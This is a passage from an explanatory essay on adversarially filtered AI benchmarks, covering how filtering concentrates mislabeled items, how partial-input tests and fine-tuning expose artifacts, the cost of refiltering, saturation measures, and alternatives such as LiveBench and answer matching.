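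Suppose a weak model has an ability of −2 and a strong model has an ability of 2. Both face two items with two options each, so g is 0.5, and a is 2 for both items. The first item is hard but correctly labeled, with b = 1 and u = 1. The weak model matches the official answer 50 percent of the time and the strong model 94 percent. The second item is mislabeled, with b = 0 and u = 0. The weak model matches the official answer 49 percent of the time and the strong model only 1 percent.

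Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with u fixed at 1 and once with u fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second curve fits better, and rank flagged items by the size of the difference. This flagged 874 items, about 5 percent of those they could analyze. One is a question about business etiquette in Japan, where the answer labeled as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

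Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95 percent were mislabeled, excluding those with no clear best answer. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent were either mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items.

These figures rely on GPT-5.4 to decide which labels were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models. The method flags items when strong models reject the official answer, so if those models share a mistake, a correct label could be flagged and then confirmed as wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that other strong models also make.

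A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the official answer, worked nearly as well, and 91.5 percent of its top 200 items were mislabeled. In a test built from items that strong models fail, the items that all of them fail are therefore the first to suspect of being mislabeled.

The method can flag a correctly labeled item as mislabeled when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. AF is designed to find such options, and none of the seven benchmarks was built with it, so the method may raise more false alarms on a dataset like HellaSwag. Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to decide which items people should review, not to change labels automatically. The method also needs many models, since precision among the top 100 items was 98 percent with all 114 models but 71 percent with seven.

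### Can people repair a filtered benchmark?

Some benchmark builders avoid the problem by filtering on something other than ordinary failures. *CoverBench* (2024), which tests whether models can check complex claims against evidence, uses items that two models got wrong when they saw the claim without the evidence. A model that lacks the evidence has less chance of finding the true answer, so its failures should be a weaker sign that the label is wrong. The gain in difficulty was smaller, though, with scores on the chosen items only 3 to 7 points lower than on a random selection.

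The other remedy is to have people check the items, but it matters whether they do so before or after filtering. Workers checked WinoGrande's questions before AFLite ran, so the filter could still concentrate any errors they had missed. In SWAG and HellaSwag, workers judged the endings that AF had chosen and could reject supposedly wrong endings that were actually good. This evidently removed most of the serious faults from HellaSwag, since both Claude and the human test-takers agreed with about 96 percent of its official answers. It was less effective at removing weaker alternatives that were still acceptable, because a worker who slightly preferred the official ending could leave them in.

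Guo's audits of image benchmarks show that the share of wrong labels left after filtering depends on how people check the images. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filter had run. About 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet, though this estimate comes from one annotator who could decide on only 140 of 200 images. For ImageNet-Hard, 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed after filtering, but 32 percent of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers.

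Those errors affect comparisons between models less than one might expect. When Guo rescored the ImageNet images using only the categories that people had found in them, the best model gained credit for some answers and lost it for others, so its accuracy rose by only 1 point. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The errors matter more to someone who uses the score to measure how much models still have to learn, since about half of the best model's original mistakes were on images where none of the accepted answers was correct.

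A filtered test can remain hard after strict checking. Of the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, Guo kept only the 444 that, according to both relabelings, showed the labeled object and nothing else from ImageNet's categories. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22 to 44 percent, which is still low for ImageNet.

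## Can a general-purpose language model serve as the filter?

A general-purpose language model can serve as the filter, and it makes filtering much simpler. A benchmark builder puts each item in a prompt and keeps the item only if the model answers incorrectly. The builder doesn't have to set aside part of the dataset for training, as WinoGrande did with 6,000 questions.

A prompted model also needs only one pass, because its answer to one item doesn't depend on which other items are in the pool. AF and AFLite need many rounds because their filter models train on the dataset, so deleting some items changes the predictions for the rest. But a prompted model can't detect a pattern that appears only across many items. If the answer to most of a benchmark's counting questions is 2, a fine-tuned model soon learns to answer 2, while a prompted model can't learn this because it gets each question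 separately.

A prompted model instead draws on its pre-training data, which may include the pages the benchmark came from, so it may answer an item correctly just because it has memorized the answer.

Some dataset builders give complete items to a panel of models and drop those that enough of the models answer correctly. Others withhold the image or the question and drop the items that models can answer anyway. Still others do train the filter, by fine-tuning a language model on part of each test item and dropping the items it learns to predict.

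### Screening questions with a panel

TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of common misconceptions, is an early example of screening with a general-purpose model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried some of the candidate questions on one model, GPT-3, and dropped most of those it answered correctly.

This made the questions harder for GPT-3 but did not remove clues from the answer options in the multiple-choice version. According to Namjoo and colleagues, other researchers later found that a small classifier could nearly match the best models without seeing the questions, using tricks such as looking for the odd one out. The benchmark's creators then released a version with two options per question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on those options alone, and it still chose the true answer 83 percent of the time.

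*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of expert questions from many fields, limited to those that leading models at the time failed to answer correctly. The first models tested scored below 10 percent, and scores have since risen sharply. Models have clearly improved, but the first scores were low partly because of the screening. If builders delete the questions that current models can answer, the first scores will be low whether the remaining questions are extremely hard or only slightly beyond those models.

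In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) checked how well the failures of a panel of models predict those of other models. Their benchmark tests whether models can recognize the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. They gave 2,200 computer-generated, four-option questions to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. Two reviewers then examined the 1,013 questions that at most two of the models answered correctly, and kept 354.

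| Panel models correct | Questions before review | Questions kept | Average accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 59.0% |

On the questions that all four panel models got wrong, the other models scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The reviewers kept 22 percent of these questions, compared with 40 percent of those that two panel models got right. They also rejected some questions to balance the benchmark, but the difference fits the pattern in ImageNet, where images that every classifier gets wrong are more often mislabeled.

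The screening was noisy, though. Three of the four panel models also took the final test of 354 questions, and together they gave 645 correct answers. During screening, all four models together had answered the same questions correctly only 565 times. At least 80 of the later correct answers were therefore to questions that the same model had previously answered incorrectly. A language model can give different answers to the same question, especially if the prompt or settings change, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the model can't answer it.

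The screening also didn't keep the benchmark hard for the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 83.9 percent in the first published results, while people without architectural training scored 35.4 percent.

### Withholding the image

A question about an image is a poor test of vision if a model can answer it from the text alone. Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *EXACT*, applied this idea to questions about videos of physical skills, such as playing the piano or repairing a bike. In each question, a model has to choose which of five expert comments fits the video. The researchers gave several language models the comments without the video and deleted any question that more than 20 percent of the models answered correctly.

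Guessing would also produce 20 percent, so this rule deletes many sound questions by chance. If five models guess independently, at least two will be right on 26 percent of the questions. This wastes questions but shouldn't otherwise bias the benchmark.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, set a higher bar for deletion and collected more answers. They filtered 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks in three steps:

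1. Five models from different developers answered each item eight times without the image. The researchers deleted items with an average accuracy above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 items.
2. Twelve models answered each remaining item eight times with the image. Deleting the items with an average accuracy above 90 percent removed another 4,954.
3. Simple rules flagged suspicious items, such as those that all 12 models had failed. Five models reviewed the flagged items twice, and people then checked the ones that most of these models considered faulty. This removed 1,569 items.

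These steps left 7,262 items, or 31 percent of the original pool.

MMGist's panel of 12 models deletes only items that nearly every model gets right, so it is much more lenient than ARCH-B's. The last step also deals with faulty items, a problem that most filters make worse. Of the 695 items in the original pool that all 12 models failed, 28 percent had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grading problem.

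Without images, the five models correctly answered 66.7 percent of the questions about diagrams in AI2D and 51.2 percent of the expert questions from many disciplines in MMMU. Sometimes the wording gives the answer away, but a model may also have learned the answer in training. After all three steps, average scores had fallen by 32.6 points on items about expert knowledge and by 8.6 points on items about visual logic. MMGist is therefore a stricter test of vision than its source benchmarks, but it tests less of the knowledge models have learned.

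### Why did MMGist's rankings hold?

Filtering lowered the average score of 27 models from 62.0 to 41.7 percent but hardly changed their order. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, and 21 models moved by at most one place. In contrast, Phang and colleagues had found that strong filters scrambled the rankings on MultiNLI.

The main reason is probably that MMGist left the models' scores spread between 24 and 65 percent, whereas the strongest filtering of MultiNLI had pushed them all close to chance.

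The models' scores stayed apart partly because of which items the filter removed. An item that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so deleting it lowers all the scores without changing their order. MMGist's second step removes items that nearly fit this description. The test is also large, and each model answers every item eight times, so luck affects the scores less.

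The correlation is less impressive than it looks because all of MMGist's items also counted toward the original ranking. Yuan and colleagues don't compare MMGist with a random 31 percent of the items, which might have preserved the order just as well. On TruthfulQA, rankings after AFLite and after random deletion were about equally close to the original.

The researchers also report that MMGist separates models 78 percent better than the original pool. They measure separation as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the average, so a lower average also raises the result. The standard deviation itself rose by only about a fifth, from 9.6 to 11.5 points.

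### Training on the test set

Even if a prompted model does badly on a benchmark without the images, a model trained on similar questions may still answer many of its questions without them. On VSI-Bench, the benchmark about objects in videos, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 25.9 without the videos. After training on 10,000 questions generated from other scenes with the same templates, it scored 44.7, still without the videos. Training raised its score by nearly as much without the videos (18.8 points) as with them (20.4 points).

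*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes a way to find such patterns before a benchmark's release:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on four parts, using the text of the questions and answer options but no images.
3. Score the model on the fifth part. The score is the probability it gives to the correct option, or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer is.
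4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the original model gets without fine-tuning.

For a question x, the result is

Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

where s is the score after fine-tuning and s₀ is the score before it. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 before fine-tuning and 0.8 afterwards, the difference is 0.5. A high value suggests that other questions in the benchmark help to give away this one. Subtracting s₀ matters because a model can also answer some questions from general knowledge, which isn't a pattern in the test set.

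The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics card for VSI-Bench. The table gives average scores without images for five benchmarks. The gains were calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
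| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use questions generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

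Fine-tuning a language model can reveal a difference between benchmarks that prompting alone misses. MMStar excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scores about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Fine-tuning raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar but by 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

On MMMU, by contrast, fine-tuning barely changes the score, but GPT-4o answers 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. This suggests that GPT-4o relies mostly on information learned in training.

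The gains depend on the details of the procedure. On CV-Bench, they ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. Questions about the same scene can also help answer one another, but keeping each scene's questions together reduced VSI-Bench's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Removing the patterns is harder than detecting them. Brown and colleagues measured success by how much higher a model scores with the videos than without them. For the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on similar questions, this gap was 12.4 points on VSI-Bench. Deleting 54 percent of the questions at random left the gap unchanged on average. Deleting the same share using the researchers' hand-written rules widened it to 16.7 points. The score without videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with videos from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened by 6.8 points for another model, Cambrian-S, but by at most 2.2 points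 for the other five models tested.

An automatic filter did less well than the rules, widening LLaVA-Video-7B's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. It repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring questions and recalculated the scores, much like AFLite. The scores came from the random forest with hand-made features, not from Qwen2-7B.

The researchers used Qwen2-7B's scores to delete questions from only one benchmark, MMMU, where they had found little to remove. As expected, deleting the 100 highest-scoring questions changed another model's gap by less than a point, which was within the range for random deletion. There is good evidence that a fine-tuned language model can detect learnable patterns, but these experiments don't show that deleting the questions it flags fixes a benchmark with many such questions.

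### Do these filters favor or punish the models used?

Fine-tuned models tend to drop in the rankings when tested on data they helped filter. This drop is less evident in prompted models. GPT-4.1 ranked fourth of 25 models on ARCH-B, ahead of several newer ones, even though it was one of the models used for screening.

The five models that answered MMGist's items without images also lost only slightly more points on average than the other 22 models (20.8 compared with 20.2). Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped four places in the ranking, but Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other 22 were probably on the panel of 12 that answered with the image.

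A smaller penalty makes sense here. MMGist averages the answers of several models, so no single model's failures decide which items stay. And a model that can't answer a question without the image may answer it easily with the image.

A filter can also favor the models it uses, if it keeps items they do well on. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, and another five, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, responded to them. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the responding models refused, and turned them into longer conversations for the final test.

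To check for bias, they compared the safety scores of 15 models from the five families with those of three models from other families. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is safer.

| Model family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Grok, GLM and Kimi (not used for filtering) | 3 | 6.17 |

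Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of Claude and GPT probably reflect better safety training rather than the filter. They point out that Gemini and DeepSeek scored below the model families that weren't used for filtering. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used both for filtering and in the final test, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1.

These comparisons can't rule out a bias toward Claude and GPT. A question needed only two refusals to stay, so if models from those two families did most of the refusing, the filter would have favored them over the other three families, and the scores fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 may also be safer than Claude Sonnet 4 regardless of the filter.

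The statistics are inconclusive too. The 15 models scored about 1.1 points higher on average than the three others. One test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but a 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 2.11, just excluding zero. The researchers acknowledge that three comparison models are too few to settle the question. Testing all the models on the 1,415 rejected questions as well would be more informative, because if the filter introduced a bias, Claude and GPT should have a larger lead on the questions it kept than on those it rejected.

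### Will the filter still work on newer models?

A filter that withholds part of the input can remove two kinds of item. The first kind follows a pattern in the dataset, such as counting questions whose answer is usually 2, and deleting enough of these items weakens the pattern for every model. The second kind can be answered from general knowledge. A newer model will probably know more than the one that did the filtering, so it may be able to answer items that the filter kept.

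Brown and colleagues found evidence of this difference when they tested three sizes of the same image model without images. The larger versions scored higher on MMMU, where success seems to come mostly from knowledge, but about the same on VSI-Bench, where patterns in the answers matter more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered Ovcharov's legal exam by trying to answer from the options alone, but this didn't protect the exam against a stronger model. Namjoo and colleagues cite this result as a warning about such filters in general. They add that when a language model picks the true answer from the options alone, it is often using knowledge of the world rather than the style of the answers.

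De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about their own filter in *ProactiveBench*, a benchmark that tests whether a model asks for help when it can't see enough to answer. If blocks hide an object, for example, the model should ask the user to move them. A sample can't test this if the model can identify the object at first glance, so the researchers deleted samples that at least 6 of 22 models answered correctly on the first try. This cut the benchmark from 17,909 samples to 7,557 and the models' average first-try accuracy from 32.5 to 6.4 percent.

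They argue that the filter "will not impact future MLLMs" (multimodal models, which accept images as well as text) because all future models will face the same samples. They also note that the 22 models come from ten families and vary widely in size, which should make the filter less dependent on any one model.

But the same samples can be harder for some models than for others. The published results cover only the 22 models used for filtering, so there was no outside model to test the claim on. Their low first-try accuracy is partly guaranteed, because the researchers deleted the samples that many of them had answered correctly. A new model with different strengths could do much better.

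On samples made from cropped photographs, GPT-5.2 scored 93.6 percent while almost never asking for help, and OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well. The researchers suspect that both models were trained on the photographs, which come from a public collection. Because the rule for deleting a sample requires six correct answers, a few unusually capable models aren't enough to remove one. If most future models can also recognize the cropped objects, that part of the benchmark will no longer measure whether they ask for help.

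## What does it cost to filter again, and what can be done instead?

Newer models eventually answer correctly many of the items that an older filter kept. Zellers and colleagues expected this to happen to HellaSwag. They planned to build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and filter model then available, and see where models failed. Sakaguchi and colleagues made a similar proposal at the end of the WinoGrande paper, calling for dynamic datasets instead of benchmarks that stay unchanged for years.

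### Is a task solved when nobody can build a harder version?

The HellaSwag paper uses this plan to define when a task is solved. Researchers build a hard dataset, models solve it, and researchers use those models to build the next one. The task itself counts as solved "only once this cycle becomes impossible".

This guards against the mistake that people made with SWAG, when BERT's high score looked like human-level common sense.

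An attempt to build a harder version can fail for reasons unrelated to the models' skill. For example, when AF used only the old LSTM's endings, BERT still scored about 75 percent, so a researcher without GPT to generate endings might have declared the task solved. AF also can't make a question harder if a filter model easily rejects all 1,023 candidate endings, because it has no harder ending to swap in.

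A much better generator causes a different problem. HellaSwag needs endings that people reject and models accept, but a generator that rarely makes mistakes would write reasonable continuations, and people could no longer say which ending was right. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the task would stay unsolved until text generation was solved, so by their criterion such a generator would solve it. The generator must have learned a fair amount about everyday events, but this wouldn't show that it can reject a bad ending. The only bad endings left to test it on would come from weaker generators, and it could recognize those by their style.

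Being able to build a harder version doesn't prove that the task is unsolved either, because a strict filter also keeps mislabeled items, which even a model with perfect common sense would get wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, ran a version of the cycle with recent language models. They used Qwen-Max to write a Chinese counterpart to HellaSwag, but the new dataset was much easier for models than the English original. A language model then rewrote wrong endings, and a new ending replaced the old one if it misled other models. People removed endings that were too hard for humans to reject. The researchers repeated this until models scored about as well as on the English dataset, which took 2,451 replacements.

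The cycle was therefore still possible, at least up to HellaSwag's level of difficulty, but that level is no longer high. On the Chinese questions in the researchers' main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4 percent and people scored 96.4 percent. The researchers deliberately stopped once the two datasets were about equally hard, so the result doesn't show whether more rounds would have challenged the best models.

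### Computing and wages

Most of AF's computation goes to retraining the filter model in every round. If HellaSwag filtered all 80,000 WikiHow contexts together, BERT-Large processed about 190,000 training questions per round, each with four endings. AFLite avoids this retraining. For WinoGrande, it needed roughly 4,500 small regressions, which took far less computation.

Wages are a larger obstacle for a small research group. Zellers and colleagues spent $23,000 on SWAG, about 20 cents per question, which would buy roughly 2,700 hours of work at the median pay of $8.57 an hour. For HellaSwag, they paid up to 37 cents per task on WikiHow questions. If each task covered one question, checking the 45,000 WikiHow questions in the final dataset once would cost up to $16,700, and they used several rounds of checks.

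WinoGrande's writers earned 40 cents per pair of sentences, and its checkers earned 3 cents per sentence. At those rates, 38,000 pairs cost about $15,000, and three checks of each of the 77,000 sentences cost about $7,000. The total, which is calculated here rather than reported, is roughly $22,000 and leaves out any fees, bonuses and trial runs. That is 29 cents for each sentence written, or $1.80 for each of the 12,282 that survived AFLite. Most of the deleted questions became extra training data.

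Running AF again means paying most of the wages again, because people have to check the new wrong endings. Running AFLite again on the same pool can cost almost nothing in wages, because people have already written and checked the questions. Someone should still recheck the questions that remain, since they are more likely to have wrong labels. The main drawback of a second AFLite pass is that it deletes more questions.

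### Fewer questions, wider margins

A score on a small test is less certain than the same score on a large one. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of test questions.

AFLite kept 26 percent of the WinoGrande questions it scored, and 1,767 of those became the test set. If another pass kept the same share, about 460 test questions would remain. A third pass would leave about 120.

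| Test questions | Margin at 80% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,767 | ±1.9 points | ±2.3 points |
| 460 | ±3.7 points | ±4.6 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±9.8 points |

With 100 questions, a model that scores 80 percent could plausibly have a true accuracy between 72 and 88 percent. A test that small would not reliably detect the 5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on WinoGrande. Filtering also tends to lower high scores toward 50 percent, where the margin of error is widest.

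A benchmark builder can avoid this by starting with more questions, but then has to pay people to write them. AF doesn't have this problem, because it keeps every question.

### Comparing scores from different versions

If an old model scored 80 percent on the original benchmark and a new model scores 60 percent on the refiltered one, the two scores can't show which model is better. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) makes the general point that the same score on different sets of items can reflect different levels of ability.

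The paper recommends a remedy from educational testing, which is to keep some items, called anchor items, in every version. The statistical model holds their difficulty constant, which puts all the versions on one scale. Without a common scale, scores from different versions aren't comparable, and the paper gives the overall scores on the two versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for language models as an example. Both versions include part of the Big Bench benchmark, which could serve as a link.

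AFLite only removes items, so anyone who saved the old models' answers can rescore those answers on the remaining items without running the models again. AF changes the wrong endings, so researchers have to retest the old models, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn them.

A random sample of items that bypass the filter would link dataset versions more fairly than items that survive it, because surviving items put the model used for filtering at a disadvantage.

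Another way to connect versions is to use models that have been tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines existing results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. An old and a refiltered version could be treated as two separate benchmarks. The method loses detail, since one number can't show that a model improved at one skill and not at another.

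### When is a rerun due?

The most obvious warning is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it with an index, which they apply to 60 text benchmarks. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of test items. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows.

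On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, if the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth scores 94, the index is 0.91, which the researchers class as very high saturation. If the fifth model scores 90 instead, the index is 0.16, which they class as low.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation. That share depends heavily on the formula, which uses √n where the ordinary standard error would use n. The researchers chose √n so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. With n, the index in the first example would be almost zero. When the researchers switched to n, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

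Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9 percent of those released in the past two years and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The trend was modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age and test set size were the two most consistent predictors in an analysis of all the factors together. Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because a larger n lowers the index when the score gap stays the same.

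Several design choices that people expect to help made no reliable difference:

- Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the study had only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence.
- Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than those with fixed options. With 31 of one kind and 28 of the other, this comparison is more informative.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

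Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial design may also help, but caution that differences in age make such comparisons uncertain.

A high index doesn't always mean that a benchmark needs more filtering. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are close together but well below the ceiling. Strong filtering can cause stagnation. Phang and colleagues' strongest filter, for example, left every model close to chance on MultiNLI. Filtering such a benchmark again would only make it smaller. If a sound test is saturated because models have mastered the skill, Akhtar and colleagues regard that as progress.

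Scores alone therefore can't show whether a rerun is needed. A partial-input test gives more direct evidence of artifacts, and a builder should repeat it after filtering. GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, was filtered with this kind of test, using prompted models. When Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the endings alone, it chose correctly 93 percent of the time on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag. The higher score may come partly from GoldenSwag's reliance on WikiHow, whose longer endings leave more room for clues. Even so, the filter clearly missed patterns that a trained model could learn.

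### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can change questions instead of deleting them, so that a memorized answer or a familiar pattern no longer works. Li and colleagues did this with 1,600 questions from HellaSwag and its Chinese counterpart, using seven kinds of change.

In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is that she lifts the weight over her head. In one variant, the model is given the lift and must choose the scene that most likely came before it. In another, she realizes she has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout, so the right answer is that none of the four endings fits. In a negated variant, the model must choose what she will not do, so an absurd ending is correct.

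GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.0 percent on the original questions to 76.1 percent on the variants, while people did about equally well on both (96.0 and 96.9 percent). All 41 models in the study did worse on the variants, though none of the models is newer than 2024.

The drop doesn't necessarily mean that models answered the original questions through artifacts, because a model may also fail a variant by handling negation badly. On the negated questions, models averaged only 9 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. For open models, the researchers took the ending with the highest probability as the answer, which favors a natural continuation even after the word "not". Giving the open models three solved examples and having them reason in English first raised their average over all the variants from 45 to 65 percent.

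Rewriting still takes human work. Qwen-Max wrote 24,260 variants. People checked all of them and kept 11,200. Some of the original variants had several correct answers, wrong options that were too easy, or a context that made no sense. Qwen-Max also wrote many of the new wrong options, which could contain artifacts of their own.

*ArenaBencher* (2025) automates the process and combines it with adversarial selection. A generator writes several new versions of each item, designed to test the same ability, and a verifier discards the invalid ones. A small random group of models from a larger pool (four when the pool has 16) then answers the rest. The versions with the highest average loss become examples in the generator's prompt for the next round. Changing the group keeps any one model's weaknesses from deciding the outcome. But a wrong answer key also produces a high loss, so the result depends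 heavily on how well the verifier catches errors.

### Replacing some questions every month

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that gets new questions on a fixed schedule. It has about 1,000 questions, based on recent material such as mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers. A program grades every answer. In one task, a model has to put the shuffled sentences of a recent film's plot summary back in order.

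Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole benchmark is renewed in roughly six months. The team first replaces the oldest tasks and those currently easiest for models, and it keeps new questions private for a month. It aims for tasks where the top models score between 30 and 70 percent. This is a kind of filtering, but it acts on whole tasks, so it doesn't single out individual questions with wrong answer keys.

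Updating the benchmark takes little work compared with typical crowdsourcing. Testing up to 50 models on 200 new questions each month requires at most 10,000 answers, and software can produce many of the questions. The team removes older models from the leaderboard to stay within the 50-model limit.

The schedule also makes versions easier to compare, because consecutive ones share about five sixths of their questions, which can serve as anchors. Versions more than six months apart share almost none, so they have to be compared through the versions in between.

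LiveBench is still running and now covers 21 datasets in seven categories, up from 18 tasks in six, according to *Position* (2026). New questions protect well against leaked answers, since a model can't have trained on an article that didn't exist yet. They protect less against artifacts, because if software generates each month's questions from the same template, a pattern in the template returns every month. The approach also needs answers that a program can check. SWAG could use new video captions every month, but people would have to check the wrong endings each time.

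### Changing how answers are graded

Artifacts in multiple-choice tests often come from the wrong options, so another remedy is to withhold the options. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a model writes an answer and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer.

They compared grading methods using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On mathematics problems, where software can check free-form answers exactly, multiple-choice results agreed with the true grades at only 0.26. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.72 when it graded without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. On two sets of exam questions, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

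Withholding the options made a nearly saturated test hard again. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20 percent, and the best model tested scored 60. Some models' rankings changed significantly. The method cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

These results apply only to questions with one correct answer that a model can work out without seeing the options. Removing questions that didn't qualify cut the question sets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Hiding the options would work less well for SWAG and HellaSwag, because a description of an everyday event has many reasonable endings. It would change little for WinoGrande, whose questions have a single answer but include both options in the sentence itself.

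Removing the answer options may also help only temporarily. Akhtar and colleagues found that free-form benchmarks are about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, so the change may lower scores once without slowing their later rise.

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions and the models' existing outputs, and changes only how the outputs are compared. A language model judges them in pairs, in a knockout tournament with increasingly detailed criteria. Ranking eight models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, cost $58.67, compared with $173.79 for judging every pair. On four saturated benchmarks, the tournament rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair.

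Both procedures use a language model as judge, so their agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right. Chen and colleagues note that a wider spread of scores isn't evidence of a valid ranking. The tournament may separate two correct programs by code quality, which is useful to know but isn't what HumanEval was designed to measure.

### Retiring the benchmark

Users can also stop using a benchmark. Hugging Face introduced a second version of its leaderboard because models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and some newer models showed signs of contamination (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*).

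Retiring a benchmark requires no more filtering, but its replacement needs the same work on questions, labels and artifacts, and older results become harder to use because the series of scores is interrupted. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a test. The decision can depend on which models are being tested. HellaSwag, for example, is still useful for comparing small models.
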